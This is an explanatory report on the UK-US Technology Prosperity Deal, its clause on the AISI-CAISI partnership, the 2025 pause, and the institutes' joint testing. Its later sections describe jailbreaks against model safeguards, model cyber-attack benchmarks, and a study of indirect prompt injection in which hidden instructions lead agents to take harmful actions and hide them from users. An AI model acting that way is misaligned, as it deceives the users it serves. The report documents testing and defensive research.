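# The UK–US Technology Prosperity Deal and its pledge of joint work between the two countries' AI institutes

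## What did the two governments promise, and what was already in place?

The Technology Prosperity Deal is a memorandum of understanding between the United Kingdom and the United States on artificial intelligence, civil nuclear energy and quantum technology. It sets out what the two governments intend to do but creates no legal obligations. President Donald Trump and Prime Minister Keir Starmer signed it on 18 September 2025 at Chequers, the prime minister's country residence, during Trump's state visit. In one item of the AI chapter, the institutes clause, the governments say they intend to advance the partnership between the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), two government bodies that test advanced AI models.

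The deal contains almost nothing else on the subject. In the text on the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* page, the clause is the last of eight bullets on AI, after items on joint research programmes, models for space missions, technology exports and workforce training. Chapters on nuclear energy and quantum technology follow, then a shorter one on matters such as research security and 6G telecommunications. The clause has no deadline, budget or named project. The two governments had already set up the partnership it concerns in April 2024, and the institutes' best-known joint work is also older than the deal.

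The memorandum is separate from the company investments that made the headlines. Two days before the signing, the UK government's *US-UK pact will boost advances in drug discovery* listed £31 billion of investments in Britain by mostly American technology companies, including £22 billion from Microsoft and £5 billion from Google. Nolan (2025), in *Big Tech companies pledge $42 billion in U.K. investments*, described these as part of a £31 billion "Tech Prosperity Deal". But the law firm Hogan Lovells pointed out in *U.S./UK Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025) that the company pledges "do not form part of the deal itself", so the two institutes' joint work does not depend on whether Microsoft builds its data centres.

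### The institutes before the deal

Both institutes date from November 2023. Michelle Donelan, then the UK technology secretary, launched the British one at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and in UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024) she called it the first state-backed organisation of its kind. Its purpose is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks that advanced AI poses, according to a minister in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute* (2025). It tests models before and after release in voluntary collaboration with their developers, and had tested more than 30 by October 2025, according to an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The American institute grew out of an executive order by President Joe Biden and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST),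 within the Department of Commerce.

Donelan and Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, signed a first memorandum on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. They also planned to run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, do technical research together, explore staff exchanges, and share information as far as laws and contracts allowed. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* said the partnership would take effect immediately.

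People outside the company can already use a publicly accessible model, so testing one requires no special access from the developer. In August 2024, the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before release, and the institute planned to work with its British counterpart on recommendations, as Nextgov reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024).

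The two institutes then jointly tested two models before their developers released them. They published results for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024, in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, and for OpenAI's o1 in December, in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Both times, staff had access to the model for a limited period, compared it with a few earlier models, and gave the developer their findings before release.

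"Joint" needs some qualification here. The institutes ran "separate but complementary tests", and the headline of MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) has the word in quotation marks. On biology, only the American institute published results. On safeguards, which they tested for Sonnet but not for o1, each institute tried its own collection of jailbreaks, meaning prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests, and each found that it could usually get through. On cybersecurity both published scores, and the scores don't agree about which model was an advance:

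| Model tested | US institute, 40 public challenges | Best comparison model | UK institute, "apprentice"-level tasks | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.5% | 35% | 36% | 29% |
| o1 | 45% | 35% | 36% | 46% |

On the American challenges, Sonnet scored slightly behind the best comparison model and o1 scored well ahead of it. On the British tasks, Sonnet scored ahead and o1 behind. Some of this is probably noise, because Sonnet's shortfall on the American set was one challenge out of 40, and NIST warned that small differences may fall within the margin of error.

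The four comparison models in the British columns for December were the same four that the institute had scored in November, but the best of them rose from 36% to 46%. This may be because the institutes had reworked their agent software, the prompts and error handling around the model, to cope with faults in the version of o1 they received. Scores like these depend heavily on such choices, so two governments that want comparable results have to settle them together. This is the first subject listed in the 2025 clause.

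Both institutes were renamed in between. Peter Kyle, Donelan's Labour successor, announced the British change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the new name reflects a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Bias and freedom of speech were outside the institute's remit, but Kyle said its work "won't change". In a letter ten days later, Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that risks might come from the models themselves, a traditional concern of AI safety, as well as from people who misuse them.

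The American renaming, on 3 June, was a bigger change. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. CAISI would be industry's main contact in government, make voluntary testing agreements with developers, and concentrate on "demonstrable risks" in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also assess adversaries' AI systems and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". On paper, that last task covers Britain, even though the British institute is CAISI's partner. Still, the two institutes' lists of risks overlap a good deal, and testing continued under the new names.

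On 12 September 2025, six days before the signing, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of that testing. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes separate jobs for the two institutes. CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for its user, and found two new ones, which OpenAI fixed within a business day. From May, AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and produced more than a dozen vulnerability reports. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes both institutes testing successive versions of the filters that Anthropic uses to stop jailbreaks, including some versions that had not yet been released. AISI wrote in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that the work "underscores the value of UK-US partnership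 on AI security".

The deal did not cause any of this, because the companies had been working with the institutes under their own voluntary agreements for a year or more before Trump and Starmer signed it. *The US-UK Technology Prosperity Deal* (Lentini and Adam, 2025), an analysis for the trade body BritishAmerican Business, treats the 2024 memorandum and the joint red-teaming (attacking a system with permission, to find its weaknesses) as background, and credits the deal with formalising the collaboration. But Donelan and Raimondo had already formalised it in April 2024.

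### The wording of the clause

The clause opens with "advancing the partnership" between CAISI and AISI, which implies that a partnership already exists. The sentence introducing all eight AI bullets is cautious, since focus areas for collaboration are only "intended to include" them. The goal is "a shared mission to promote secure AI innovation", which echoes "security" in the British institute's new name and "innovation" in the American one's. The word "safety", which was in both old names, occurs only once in the memorandum, in the chapter on nuclear energy.

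The deal then lists the means, and the word "including" leaves the list open-ended. The institutes are to work "towards best practices in metrology and standards development for AI models", which doesn't require them to finish a standard. Metrology is the science of measurement, and for AI models it means tests whose results are reliable and comparable, which the cyber scores of 2024 were not. Lawyers at Hogan Lovells thought the deal's emphasis on common standards and security was driven in good part by a wish to outpace China, and that it might restrict some Chinese companies in British and American markets.

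Another item is "improving understanding of the most advanced model capabilities". This probably requires someone to test models, and the opening paragraph of the AI chapter refers to the two countries' expertise in "metrology and evaluations". But one institute can also improve its understanding by reading the other's reports. The last item, "exchanging talent between the Institutes", is the easiest to check because it requires people to move between them. The clause sets no number of people or length of stay.

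Joint evaluation, pre-deployment testing and access to models are all absent from the clause. How much this matters depends on what the governments had promised before, and here the official summary of the 2024 memorandum is the natural comparison:

| Subject | April 2024 memorandum (summary) | September 2025 clause |
|---|---|---|
| Joint tests | At least one, on a publicly accessible model | Absent |
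| Evaluation methods | A shared approach to methods, infrastructure and processes | Best practices in metrology |
| Standards | International standards for AI safety testing, with other governments | Best practices in developing standards for AI models |
| Research | Joint technical research on AI safety | Better understanding of the most advanced capabilities |
| Staff | "Explore" exchanges | "Exchanging talent" |
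| Information | Sharing across all activities, within laws and contracts | Absent |

On tests and information the older text is stronger. On staff the newer one is, if only by a verb.

The record on model access is less clear. AI Security Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*, its notice of the 2024 agreement, includes the words "share model access", but the UK government summary has only the general line about information. Companies gave access under voluntary agreements, so neither government could promise the other access that a company had not agreed to give. Pre-deployment testing was not in the 2024 summary either, and the institutes did it because developers let them. The governments left out an explicit intention to test models jointly, while early access still depended on the companies. Joint testing remained possible, and AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's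 work* lists a joint evaluation with CAISI from July 2026.

The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* says the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership, which is bolder than the clause's wording supports. Apart perhaps from the exchange of talent, the clause contains no strengthening that anyone could verify. "Refocuses" is more informative, although the word does not appear in the memorandum. The clause now puts measurement and standards first and no longer includes joint tests, which fits the new mission Lutnick had given CAISI in June.

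The UK government described the partnership slightly differently to its own public, saying it would advance "the science of AI security" and promote the safety of citizens. Britain's own AI action plan pairs innovation with safety and assurance, but in Pinsent Masons' *US-UK deal envisages policy to support AI adoption*, the technology lawyer Sarah Cameron found no trace of those sentiments in the signed memorandum.

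CAISI restated the clause a week after the signing, in NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). The wording is almost identical, but it omits the exchange of talent and says the two institutes "continue to work towards" the rest. The notice is only three paragraphs long, so the omission may not matter, but "continue" fits the history better than "refocuses" does.

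### The closing provisions

The memorandum closes with two short sections on how the deal operates and how it can end. These sections matter to the institutes at least as much as the clause does.

The governments state that the memorandum creates no legally binding obligations. If CAISI never sent a scientist to London, the British government could object but would have no legal claim. Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, described the deal in Parallel Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026) as a "political and policy-level understanding". *UK-US Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025), a summary by the British trade body techUK, goes too far in describing the memorandum as "committing" the two governments to deeper cooperation.

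The memorandum also does not commit either side to spend anything. *Deconstructing the UK US Tech Prosperity Deal*, a hostile commentary in Computer Weekly, correctly says there is "no money on the table". The institutes must therefore fund any exchange of staff or shared research from budgets they get by other routes.

In another provision, the governments state that they do not intend the deal's memorandum "to alter or affect any existing agreements" between them. These include the April 2024 memorandum, so the older partnership should survive whatever happens to the deal. The deal also does not affect the institutes' arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which are not agreements between governments. The older partnership still depends on political will, because the 2024 memorandum is also a list of intentions, and the governments that agreed it, Rishi Sunak's and Joe Biden's, have both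 left office.

Either government can end the deal by written notice. The two governments then try to agree on an end date. If they cannot, the deal ends 180 days after the notice.

The governments intend to convene a ministerial working group within six months to set priorities and oversee joint initiatives. They also intend to hold formal discussions of progress within twelve months and every year after that. Both periods run from the day the memorandum "becomes operative". Lentini and Adam expected the working group by mid-March 2026, counting six months from the signing, which they date to 16 September, two days early. But the memorandum's wording gave no way to work out a date for the meeting. Lentini and Adam also complained that the commitments lack measurable targets, and they had heard that the two governments were sharing implementation guides internally. Those guides may contain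 more detail on the institutes than the public text does.

According to the White House copy, the memorandum becomes operative "alongside substantive progress being made to formalize and implement" the Economic Prosperity Deal. The two countries reached that trade deal on 8 May 2025. It covers American tariffs on British cars and aerospace products, and access to markets for farm goods. It isn't legally binding either, according to the UK Trade and Business Commission's *What is in the US-UK tariff deal?*. The memorandum doesn't define substantive progress or assign anyone to decide when there has been enough. The 2025 plan for the two institutes' scientists to compare measurements and swap staff therefore depends on progress in trade talks. The 2024 agreement had no such condition in its official summary and began at once.

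The governments can end the memorandum by notice or modify it by written mutual decision, but the text has no procedure for a pause. When the United States paused the deal in December 2025, the memorandum therefore did not specify how to announce a pause, how long one could last, or whether the institutes should carry on in the meantime.

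## Why did the United States pause the deal, and what did the pause cover?

The United States paused the deal in December 2025, less than three months after signing it, apparently to put pressure on Britain in trade talks. The reported complaints were about tax, online safety, food and industrial goods, not the two AI institutes.

The New York Times first reported the pause on 13 December, in *U.S.-U.K. Trade Deal Hits Stumbling Block* (2025), and attributed it to disagreements about Britain's digital regulations and food safety rules. American officials had told the British government about the pause earlier that month, according to PYMNTS (2025). On 15 December British officials confirmed to the Financial Times that the deal had been suspended the week before, according to Reuters' *US suspends technology deal with Britain, FT reports* (2025). Peter Kyle, the trade secretary and former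 technology secretary, was in the United States that same week. His office said he had stressed "keeping up momentum" and that the two sides would negotiate further in January, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US pauses US$40bil technology deal with Britain* (2025).

Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, explained the American position on X on 16 December. "In line with Section III" of the deal, he wrote, the United States hoped to resume work once Britain had made "substantial progress in implementing its commitments" under the Economic Prosperity Deal, the trade arrangement of May 2025 (China Daily, 2025). TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal* reported that the British government said in response that it wanted to resume talks promptly. A spokesman for Starmer would not discuss "live negotiations" but called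 it "natural and normal" for countries to put their own interests first.

Washington was still pursuing AI cooperation with Britain outside the deal. On 12 December the State Department named Britain as a partner in Pax Silica, a new American-led group for cooperation on AI and critical minerals, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Competitiveness Check*. This fits the Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025), in which officials suggested that the United States was using the technology package as leverage for concessions on food and industrial goods.

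### The American complaints

The Digital Services Tax takes 2% of the revenue that large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. It applies only to companies with revenues above £500 million worldwide and £25 million from users in Britain (Kirkwood, 2026, *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*). Trump's first administration argued that the tax discriminated against American companies such as Google and Amazon, and Trump has since called it "overseas extortion".

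The Online Safety Act, passed in 2023, requires online platforms to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. American critics see it as a threat to free speech. The complaints about food and industrial goods concern non-tariff barriers, which are rules that keep products out without taxing them. Britain's bans on hormone-treated beef and chlorine-washed chicken are the usual examples.

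It isn't certain which complaint mattered most. The New York Times cited both digital rules and food safety, while the Financial Times stressed food and industrial goods. An unnamed official told the Financial Times that the tax was "a red herring". Kate Joseph, a British trade official who had been in the negotiations, told the Business and Trade Committee on 9 March 2026 that the tax had "not been a big feature" of the trade talks and that American trade negotiators had not been pushing on online safety (*UK trade with the US, India and EU*, 2026). But the trade body techUK had told the same committee that it knew the tax was under discussion.

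Both accounts could be true. Joseph acknowledged that Trump's officials had complained about the tax to other parts of the British government, and said it was for the two countries' treasuries to discuss. British officials also had a reason to play down the idea that tax or online safety was negotiable. Still, food and product standards were probably the main obstacle in the trade talks themselves. Varun Chandra, the prime minister's special envoy, listed the "longstanding red lines" as economic security, food standards, agriculture and dealings with third countries, and did not mention the digital tax.

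The British government replied in December that it would not negotiate away its digital regulations or its tax, and that the May trade deal had let in more American beef without lowering British standards. Chris Bryant, the trade minister who appeared with Joseph in March, repeated that Britain would not surrender its food standards. He said such talks sometimes come down to "red line meets red line".

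Britain was ahead of the United States in carrying out its commitments on beef. Lentini and Adam (2026), in *UK-US Economic Prosperity Deal One-Year Progress Review*, record that Britain opened a duty-free quota of 13,000 tonnes for American beef on 30 June 2025. The United States published its matching quota for British beef on 31 December, two weeks after Kratsios's statement. When he made that statement, the two governments had also just reached a deal in principle on pharmaceuticals. But six months after signing the trade deal they had made little progress on non-tariff barriers, so Kratsios had a better case there than on tariffs. Both countries had made commitments on those barriers, but he asked only Britain for progress.

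### A pause without notice

Section III makes the memorandum's start depend on "substantive progress" on the trade deal, and TechInformed connected Kratsios's statement to this condition. If there had not been enough progress, the United States could treat the memorandum as not yet in effect, and so would not need to give notice to discontinue it. There was no agreed test of progress, so Washington could decide for itself whether the condition had been met.

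The memorandum's condition concerns when the deal starts, but Kratsios used it to explain why work that had already started should stop. The memorandum also refers to progress in general, whereas he made Britain's own performance the test. Britain could have disputed this reading, but the memorandum isn't legally binding, so winning the argument would not have obliged the Americans to do anything. The informal route had one advantage for both sides, as they could restart the work without signing a new deal.

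### What stopped

Some reports described the pause as a halt to talks, and others as a halt to implementation. The second description is more accurate, because the two governments had finished negotiating the memorandum in September and trade talks continued after the pause. The Americans stopped official work to carry out the memorandum. The talks that British ministers wanted to resume were about restarting that work.

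Companies had pledged about $40 billion of their own money, and these pledges were not part of the memorandum, but many reports gave the impression that Washington had frozen the investment. Courea (2025), for example, wrote in *Washington freezes Britain’s £31bn ‘step change’ tech deal* that the United States had paused "its promised multibillion-pound investment". The Washington Examiner cited a BBC report that the investment plans were believed to be unaffected. Hugh Milward of Microsoft later told MPs, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that the deal had been "helpful in focusing our attention", which is a weaker claim than saying that the investment depended on it. Kirkwood reports that companies have since abandoned some of the pledges, but does not attribute this to the pause.

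Some of the government work either continued through the pause or later resumed. Bryant told MPs in March that the deal was "a series of chunks", some progressing and some paused. The clearest official account is Bryant's letter of 8 May, which Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister of State for Trade* (2026) quotes.

| Part of the deal | What ministers and officials told Parliament, January to June 2026 |
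|---|---|
| Civil nuclear energy | The two governments reopened collaboration in January |
| Quantum technology | Bryant said research was moving forward; MPs had heard that work on benchmarks had stalled |
| Cooperation between companies | Joseph understood that much of it was continuing |
| Ministerial working group | It would meet when cooperation resumed "in full" |
| Partnership between AISI and CAISI | No mention in the ministers' answers or in the March evidence on the deal |

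Bryant's evidence on quantum technology was not very convincing. When Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, objected that the benchmarking work had stalled, Bryant replied with an example from nuclear fusion. Bryant also pointed out that the technology department, not his own, was in charge of the deal. Lentini and Adam's review, also from May, supports the less optimistic account that most of the work had been paused for several months, with a limited restart in civil nuclear energy.

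On 16 December a member of the House of Lords asked how the suspension would affect collaboration in AI and advanced technologies. Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied on 2 January, according to Parallel Parliament. She mentioned advances in sharing quantum research and a joint venture in fusion, but did not name either institute or give any example of joint work on AI. Ministers did not name the institutes in their later written answers on the deal, and Kratsios did not name them in the part of his statement that news reports quoted. An official may have addressed the point elsewhere, for instance in a Commons debate or on an institute's website, so this silence does not prove that the partnership was unaffected.

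Formally, the pause probably covered the institutes clause. Bryant's May letter named civil nuclear energy as the only area that had reopened, which implies that the AI chapter was still paused. In practice, the pause could stop much less, because neither the 2024 memorandum nor the institutes' agreements with AI companies depended on trade talks. The institutes published a joint evaluation in July 2026, when the deal had still not fully resumed.

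### From the January talks to a partial revival

British ministers were reluctant to confirm the pause. On 27 January 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the junior technology minister, was asked in a written question whether the deal "has been suspended". He did not answer yes or no in his reply, recorded on Parallel Parliament, but said the government looked forward to "resuming work".

In February the Financial Times reported that talks on the deal had restarted, according to Kirkwood, though this did not mean that the work itself had. Asked on 26 February for a date for formal negotiations, Narayan gave none but described "regular discussions" with the Americans about resuming the work, according to Parallel Parliament. That month, Chandra hoped to conclude the trade deal in the first half of 2026.

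The trade talks soon became harder to predict. In February the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law Trump had used did not authorise tariffs, which removed the 10% tariff on most British goods. The administration then brought in a temporary 10% tariff under a different law. In early March, during the conflict in Iran, Trump told The Sun that the relationship with Britain was "obviously not what it was". A few days later, Bryant told MPs that the trade process was still on track.

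By April the two governments were still discussing "future governance and delivery timelines" for the deal's joint initiatives, according to Narayan in Parallel Parliament, though one would expect them to have settled these soon after signing. *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU* (Martuscelli, 2026) reports that Kyle nevertheless proposed in June that Britain and the European Union explore something similar.

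Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister that summer. Before taking office, Burnham had suggested that his government would enforce technology regulation more firmly and drop Starmer's "tech boosterism". Days before the handover, British diplomats tried to reassure Trump's officials that Burnham would not target American technology companies, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026).

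The Digital Services Tax then became a separate dispute. Trump threatened 100% tariffs on countries that introduce such taxes, and in August the Burnham government indicated it was willing to "discuss" Britain's. According to a Politico report that Kirkwood cites, the government planned to replace the tax once there was "a global solution", rather than scrap it outright. Even so, this was a softer position than in December, when ministers had said they would not negotiate the tax away.

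The two countries continued to deal with each other on other AI matters. Koopman (2026) reported in *Burnham and Trump strike UK-US defence AI deal* that Burnham was due to announce a separate agreement on AI for defence when he met Trump in New York in September. In October, Washington reversed its position on British testing of American models, according to a Telegraph story summarised in Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). Kirkwood wrote on 27 October that the technology deal had "tentatively returned to the negotiating table" but that its revival "remains partial".

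Neither government appears to have declared the memorandum operative. A month after the signing, Narayan was still writing in Parallel Parliament of it "becoming operative". When the MP Dan Aldridge asked in March whether the deal was operational, Bryant discussed its separate parts but gave no start date. Joseph confirmed that the ministerial working group had not met and knew of no timetable for it. Asked about the group again in the spring, the government replied on 5 June only that "ministerial-level discussions" were continuing, according to UK Parliament's written questions service.

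There is no sign that the group has met since, or that the two governments have held the first annual review. The review would have been due by 18 September 2026, counting from the signing. But if the memorandum never took effect, neither government has technically missed a deadline.

### What should Britain concede?

The British government argues that the deal is worth reviving because it makes useful projects happen. Bryant told MPs that these projects "would not have happened without that co-operation" between governments. Lentini and Adam, writing for companies that trade across the Atlantic, want both governments to put new political effort into the underlying trade deal. They think small, low-risk steps on product testing and digital trade could help business without reopening the most sensitive disputes. Aldridge said that uncertainty about the deal's status was confusing the companies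 involved.

The main objection to reviving the deal is that Britain could give up its freedom to regulate in return. Kirkwood asks whether the government will trade away digital regulatory powers for closer ties with Washington, and doubts that Britain gains much from the deal. Campaign groups have urged Burnham to keep the digital tax, which the government expects to raise about £1 billion in 2026–27. The British Standards Institution, which develops the country's technical standards, warned the committee that adopting the American approach to regulation could lead to a hard border in Northern Ireland.

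In *Build, don’t beg*, Byrne doubts that the deal is worth a large concession. Blackstone, Microsoft and CoreWeave told Byrne's committee that they would invest in Britain despite the suspension, and complained about energy costs, planning and slow connections to the electricity grid. Byrne also argues that if Britain became a "passive rule-taker" of American digital standards, companies would find it harder to use the country as a base for selling to the EU.

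How much Britain would have to give up depends on which American complaint is holding up the deal. If it is non-tariff barriers, the modest steps that Lentini and Adam propose might count as progress. If Washington also insists on changes to the digital tax or online safety law, Britain would have to concede much more. The institutes clause alone would hardly justify those concessions, because the two institutes were already working together without the deal.

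## What have the two institutes done together since the signing?

Since September 2025 the two institutes have published one joint evaluation of an AI model, and staff from both have co-written a research paper on the security of AI agents. The institutes have also worked on testing guidance within a network of ten governments. There is no public sign that they have exchanged staff. Most of this work appeared while the deal was on hold, and none of the publications mentions the deal.

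The American institute has since changed its name again, and by November 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The US government now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, as Terrill (2026) explains in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*. The joint publications came out under the old name, CAISI.

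### The joint test of Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to make it open-weight by 27 July, so that anyone could download and run it. On 17 July, David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, called it "concerning" that a Chinese model had taken the top spot on a public coding leaderboard for the first time, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

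The institutes published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after the model's release. They tested only how well the model could carry out cyber-attacks. Unlike the joint tests of 2024, this assessment covered a model that was already public.

Their first test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. Each of its 41 tasks uses a real flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn the flaw into a working attack, passing milestones that lead up to the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target. Partial progress counts toward the score, so Kimi K3 could score 32% without completing any attack.

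The second test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The table combines the institutes' results with two figures from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*: the American models' average on ExploitBench and the number of full exploits by GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model before Kimi K3.

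| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Full exploits, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. If the average of 17 steps covers all ten, the other nine stopped at about step 15 on average. The two best American models completed the attack in six and seven attempts out of ten. One success shows that Kimi K3 can complete the attack, but with only ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own if someone told it to and gave it initial access.

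The institutes also placed the models on a general scale of cyber capability, on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task, its odds are 1 to 1, and a model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance. If the weaker model's chance is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, the stronger model's odds are 10 to 9, or a chance of about 53%. A 200-point lead multiplies the odds by the square root of ten, about 3.2. The Decoder wrongly described 400 points as a tenfold increase in probability, which would turn a 50% chance into 500%.

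Kimi K3's position on this scale is less certain than the other models' because the institutes estimated it from ExploitBench alone, while the other estimates used more tests in more areas of cybersecurity. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run, and they called the whole assessment preliminary. The simulated network also has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a deliberately built route to the end.

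Another caveat is that the institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure the most the models could do. An ordinary user would get less help from them with an attack. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. The results therefore compare the models' capabilities, and are little evidence of which one is more useful to a criminal.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the result as a sign of American dominance in AI. He had reacted similarly to an earlier test that CAISI ran alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*. The American lead on these two tests was large, but they covered only cyber-attacks. Ro Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, instead quoted the finding about safeguards in a letter of 13 August, in which he complained that CAISI had stopped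 publishing some of its results.

The gap also became part of an argument about how Moonshot had built Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused the company of distilling Anthropic's model Fable, which means training Kimi K3 on Fable's outputs. The Decoder suggested that this might explain the weak cyber scores, since Anthropic blocks advanced cyber requests and few such outputs would be available to copy. This is a guess, and the scores can be explained well enough without it, because Chinese open-weight models were already behind on cyber-attacks.

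The institutes worked together more closely on the Kimi K3 test than on the 2024 tests, publishing one set of cyber results under both names instead of separate scores. They also seem to have pooled their methods, because AISI had already been using the simulated network in its own work, while the capability scale comes from earlier published reports and the charts are credited to CAISI.

### Measurement and standards

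The institutes' main joint research on measurement concerns AI agents, systems that use tools such as email or a code editor to carry out tasks. An attacker can hide instructions in something the agent will read, such as a message or a web page, and the agent may follow them without the user noticing. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies these attacks by analysing a public competition run by Gray Swan, an AI security company.

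The competition's 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent both took the harmful action and concealed it in its reply to the user. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These rates aren't estimates of real-world risk. Unlike most real attackers, the participants could see the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. But a 0.5% rate means one success in 200 attempts, and a busy agent may read thousands of outside documents a day.

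Dziemian and colleagues' more useful finding for measurement came from trying successful attacks on other models. The 44 attacks in their sample that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus. A test made up of easy attacks could therefore make a well-defended model look invulnerable. Fixed sets of attacks also go out of date quickly, which is why Gray Swan planned to repeat the competition.

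Gray Swan led the work, and the two institutes had smaller roles. AISI sponsored the competition together with AI companies and helped design the scenarios. CAISI contributed to the method of analysis, according to its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Three CAISI staff and two AISI staff helped write the paper. Gray Swan agreed to share the full data with both institutes, while each company would get only the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones. CAISI intends to use the data to improve its security tests.

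The first round took place in the last quarter of 2025, after the signing, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. But the arrangement behind it predates the deal. In March and April 2025, Gray Swan ran a similar competition with $171,800 in prizes and judges from both institutes, according to its *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*. The American institute joined as a judge in the final phase, as Gray Swan (2025) announced on 2 April.

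The institutes have worked on common testing practices mostly through a larger group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members include the European Union, Japan and Canada as well as Britain and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its new name at a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025. CAISI hosted the meeting, and Britain became the Network's coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

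In February 2026 the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science published a list of points on which they agreed. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* says, for example, that evaluators should decide in advance what they are testing for and give enough detail for others to repeat the test. The US institute's account, CAISI's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), credited much of this consensus to CAISI's own work, including its draft guide to automated tests of language models, NIST AI 800-2. The draft was open for public comment until 31 March, according to CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

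The Network's first full guidance followed in July. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) described the guidance as building on existing publications, "most notably NIST AI 800-2", which was an American draft. Britain had undertaken to lead the work as coordinator. The result is quite close to what the institutes clause calls "best practices in metrology".

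The guidance also addresses the problem that made the 2024 scores so hard to compare. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) says evaluators should always score different models by the same criteria. They may vary prompts and settings between models to find the best each one can do, but they should record what they changed and how it affected the results. The guidance leaves agent tests and red-teaming, the kinds of testing the two institutes did together, largely to other documents. The members plan to pay particular attention to agents next.

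The two institutes belong to the same network but don't work together on everything it does. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests of AI agents by nine of the network's ten members, all but the United States. AISI led the cybersecurity part. The American absence can't be a result of the pause, because AISI had already announced the exercise in July 2025.

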